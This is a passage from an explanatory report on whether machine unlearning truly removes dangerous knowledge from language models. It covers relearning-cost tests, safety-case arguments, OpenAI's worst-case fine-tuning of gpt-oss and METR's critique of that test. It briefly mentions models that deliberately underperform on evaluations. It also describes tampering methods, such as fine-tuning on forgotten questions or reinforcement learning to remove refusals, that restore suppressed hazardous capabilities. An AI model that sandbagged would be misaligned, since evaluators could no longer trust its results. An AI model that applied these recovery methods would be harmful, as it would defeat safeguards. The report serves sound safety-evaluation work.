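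UNDO did less well on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

### Relearning cost as a measure of absence

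With a filtered model for comparison, a tester can express relearning speed as a ratio:

$$\text{relative cost} = \frac{\text{tokens the unlearned model needs to reach the original's level}}{\text{tokens the filtered model needs}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the unlearned model has no head start. In the Wikipedia experiment, the value is 13/92, or about 0.14, for RMU and 1 for selective gradient masking. The unlearned model and the model it is compared with must have the same size and get the same fine-tuning, because the absolute cost of recovery is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The protein models had no hidden knowledge and recovered for less than $80, while a suppressed model with hundreds of times as many weights could cost more than that to recover.

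The kind of text that restores a capability helps distinguish filtered models from suppressed ones as much as the amount does. Training on Wikipedia text did not help the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, while training on five samples of permitted text restored most of an RMU model's biosecurity score. Filtered models learn what is in the new training text and closely related material, whereas suppressed models often recover facts that are not in the text.

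As in any relearning test, the tester should also check that the unlearned model can still learn something harmless. Cost is a harder problem, because the right comparison for a frontier model is a second model of the same size trained on filtered data, and a developer who could afford that might as well deploy it. A smaller filtered model would be cheaper, but it isn't clear how to extrapolate its result to the full-size model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger fraction of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in language models.

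## What low scores can support in a safety claim

Few developers can afford to train a filtered twin of every model, so most will have to decide without one whether to release an unlearned model. They can set out their reasoning in a safety case, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two arguments that a low score might support. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do something harmful "even absent any safeguards". In a control argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do it with its safeguards in place. If unlearning removed a capability, the developer can argue inability. If unlearning only suppressed it, then unlearning is itself a safeguard, and the developer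 has to show that it will withstand attempts to break it. A benchmark score can be equally low in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the score which argument to make.

### An inability argument, step by step

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), wrote a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts with a broad claim and breaks it into claims specific enough to test:

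| Step | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The claims below |
| Kinds of attack | Familiar attacks pose no unacceptable risk, and neither do new kinds | For familiar attacks, the claims below; for new kinds, monitoring and an emergency plan |
| Risk models | The model does not raise particular attackers to a higher level, such as a technical non-expert to that of a cybersecurity apprentice | Published research and outside review |
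| Proxy tasks | It scores below the apprentice's level on finding and exploiting software flaws | Expert opinion and tests of how well real people do |
| Result | The score stayed below that level in each way of testing | Test results and independent checks |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires | Records of their work, a watch on new techniques, and fine-tuning |

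The low score shows how the model performed on the benchmark, but it is evidence of what the model can do only if the claim about elicitation is also true. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to state and defend that claim.

Goemans and colleagues let the required effort depend on the attacker. Limited elicitation is enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but testers need the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning to represent a sophisticated one. They should keep improving these until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings diminishing returns. They should then give independent reviewers a report and transcripts of the test runs. They should also follow public leaderboards to see whether others have found better techniques.

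Goemans and colleagues also list ways this evidence could mislead. People who find better techniques may keep them secret, and a government may have better fine-tuning data than the testers. The template covers under-elicitation caused by testers who don't try hard enough or by a model that deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues assume, without supporting evidence, that these are the only important sources.

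Unlearning makes that assumption less reliable, because the training may defeat some elicitation methods and not others. Diminishing returns are therefore a poor reason to stop testing. When Li, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on general instructions, they recovered so little of the lost performance that a tester might reasonably have stopped there, but fine-tuning on just four of the forgotten questions recovered nearly all of it.

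The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities in future work. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of the risk model, the proxy tasks and the result, but only 60% sure that elicitation was adequate. If these judgments are independent, the developer's confidence in the whole argument should be

$$0.95^3 \times 0.6 \approx 0.51.$$

Complete certainty about the first three would raise this only to 0.60. Writing more benchmark questions would therefore help much less than better elicitation.

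Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds to protect against attackers with better techniques than the tester's. This works if the tester has some idea how much a better technique could raise the score. With an unlearned model, a better technique could restore everything that unlearning removed. Suppose a developer considers a score of 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions dangerous and requires a 20-point margin, which sets the threshold at 30%. The best RMU model tested by Che and colleagues scored 26% and would pass, but their strongest tampering attack raised its score to 57%.

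### Testing the model before its mitigations

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that, to put an upper bound on risk, "tests should be run on models whose capabilities are not suppressed by mitigations". Their reason is that anyone who steals or downloads a model can easily fine-tune its safeguards away.

For unlearning, this means starting from the original model's score. If the original model isn't dangerous, the safety case doesn't need unlearning. If it is, the developer should assume that the unlearned model is equally dangerous, and give unlearning credit only for removing capabilities that strong elicitation fails to recover. In the earlier worked example, the original model's 70% would have been a safe upper limit, though using it gives unlearning no credit, while the suppressed model's 28% would have been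 far too low.

Even the original model's score may underestimate what it can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating such scores as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. Publishing scores from before and after unlearning would let outsiders see how much of a safety claim depends on the unlearning.

Shah and colleagues consider a capability completely removed if restoring it takes about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it, which corresponds to a relative cost of 1 in the comparison with filtered models. They describe complete removal as technically elusive so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that researchers have proposed limiting harmful knowledge to make open-weight models resist tampering, but that this has been hard to do robustly.

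How much elicitation a developer should attempt is less settled. Shah and colleagues consider requiring more effort than an attacker would make, but reject this as probably too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time. Redwood Research's argument for an upper bound depends on something close to this requirement, because testers can stand in for attackers only if they are at least as capable. A developer can reasonably do less, but should then call the result an estimate rather than an upper bound.

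### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that, because anyone can fine-tune such a model, a rigorous assessment should include the changes that a malicious party could feasibly make. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but it had not used unlearning. A low score could therefore have reflected missing knowledge, refusal or ordinary lack of skill.

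In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing. They also trained it on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges.

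They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", its term for capability that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm. A model at this level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The largest change came on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than experts, who scored about 20%.

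Other scores stayed low. The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point, and was about level with o3 on average across four outside tests. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, though on most tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as it was before the extra training.

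Fine-tuning made little difference in hacking. The model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no refusal to undo, and none of its versions beat o3. Its failures came mostly from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of elicitation, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

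OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and the results contributed to the decision to release the original model. These results are much better evidence than a low score on the released version would have been, because the testers had skills and equipment that few attackers could match.

The study also shows why a developer can't assume a model lacks knowledge just because its training data was filtered. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that did about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After both models were given the same training not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, although it had seen only half as much biology-related text. They suggest that an attacker may gain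 little from adding more biology text. However, they did not train gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that the filter had removed, which they acknowledge could have raised its scores.

### Objections to the gpt-oss study

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It asked OpenAI to report which failures came from refusal and which from lack of capability, and to fine-tune on material closer to the protocol test. OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's breakdown adds up to eight. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days, did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

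METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them, which weakens the comparison with o3. Because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, the comparison seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, the protocol test. Outsiders can't check a claim that a score is safely low unless they know what score would be too high, however well the developer elicits the model's capabilities.

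Wallace and colleagues also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This underestimate strengthens their conclusion that gpt-oss adds little to the existing risk, because most differences in the tests favoured gpt-oss. A model that adds little risk can still be dangerous, though. They warn that a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a high level of risk without any single release making an obvious difference.

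The results also apply only to the kind of attacker assumed in the tests. METR was not asked to consider better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. OpenAI can't withdraw the model if techniques improve. Goemans and colleagues point out that a safety case for an open release therefore needs more foresight than one for a service that the developer can switch off.

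### What rules and company policies ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation. The methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and how the company expects people to use the model. These methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time per answer.

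A multiple-choice score after unlearning would be poor evidence for meeting this standard. The requirement to match potential misusers matters most for open-weight models. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

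*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough. OpenAI scored 90% on this, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

Scores were lower on related criteria. No company scored above 50% for explaining how it accounts for fine-tuning, tools and other improvements made after training, and seven scored 10% or less. Ten companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes in the outside world, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation. None scored above 25% for having outsiders vet its evaluation methods. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written down, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. OpenAI's 90% is also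 compatible with METR's complaint, because a company can describe its elicitation well without publishing the result that would make it hold back a model.

### When suppression may be enough

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers may not need to remove dangerous knowledge from its model. Its customers can't prune the model or read its hidden states, and if they can't get the knowledge out, it matters less whether it is still there. Shah and colleagues accept that researchers dispute whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge, but think suppressing it could still help protect closed models.

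*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives reasons to doubt that removal is the right standard. Nobody can say exactly which documents a capability comes from, and removing documents doesn't guarantee safe outputs. One image model was trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw something very like him, because its training data included people's holiday photographs.

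The same paper notes that the law sometimes accepts suppression. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled on requests to make Google stop showing certain personal information in its search results. Google had to suppress the results in the relevant jurisdictions but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. According to the paper, courts would probably judge suppression in AI models by whether the effort was reasonable, which would depend partly on how hard the information is to extract afterward.

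These are good arguments against demanding proof that no trace of a capability remains. They are weaker against Shah and colleagues' definition, which is based on how hard a capability is to restore and doesn't require anyone to identify the documents it came from. A reasonable-effort standard also fits privacy better than weapons, because a single successful extraction of weapons knowledge could do far more damage. But for a closed service, the case for suppression is strong as long as the company actually controls how people use the model.

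If the weights are stolen, the company loses that control. The thief could fine-tune the model and might recover nearly all of the original model's knowledge. A company that relies on suppression should therefore protect the unlearned model's weights as carefully as the original's. If it assumes that the low score makes the weights safe to handle, unlearning could even increase the risk.

Fine-tuning services weaken the company's control over the model even if no one steals it. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, found that existing defences against misuse of such services were ineffective. Fine-tuning on text with no hazardous content can also restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed, and a company that screens customers' data only for hazardous content will miss such text. The company could stop offering fine-tuning for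 the model, or reapply the unlearning after each customer's training, as McKinney and colleagues did. If it reapplied the unlearning, it would have to test the resulting model again.

Users who adapt their prompts after each failure threaten every service. Results for ELM in tests by Che and colleagues suggest that these users may still get much less from a model than someone who has the weights. Company testers can look for these adaptive attacks before release, and monitoring can catch some of the users who keep trying. The AI Security Institute gives its testers a checklist that includes fixing obvious failures, using outside tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help. Its researchers also report what didn't work.

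Like suppression, removal would not protect against every prompt, since even a model trained on filtered data can use facts that a user pastes in. To guard against this, a company needs filters and monitoring whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer can avoid many of these problems by claiming less. For every claim below, the developer should also say in advance what result would be too high to support it, and check that a low score doesn't come from general damage to the model. Unlearning can never support the last claim, though restoring the knowledge to an unlearned model might take as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

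| Claim | Least evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not answer ordinary users" | Low scores on held-out questions, with the answer formats and sampling settings of the real service | Skilled or persistent users, and anyone who has the weights |
| "Resists determined prompting" | Failed attacks by testers at least as capable as the expected attackers, who adapt their prompts, take many samples, supply relevant facts, and use methods known to work on password-locked models | Fine-tuning, stolen weights and prompting techniques that nobody has found yet |
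| "Cannot be cheaply restored by fine-tuning" | Little recovery after fine-tuning on unrelated, related and forgotten material with a wide range of settings, or after rounding and pruning; normal learning of harmless tasks; an estimated cost of recovery | Attackers with more money or better methods than the tests assumed |
| "Never had the knowledge" | Records of the training data, a check of what the filter missed, low scores under strong elicitation, and no recovery from unrelated text | Learning the material from new text, or using facts supplied in a prompt |
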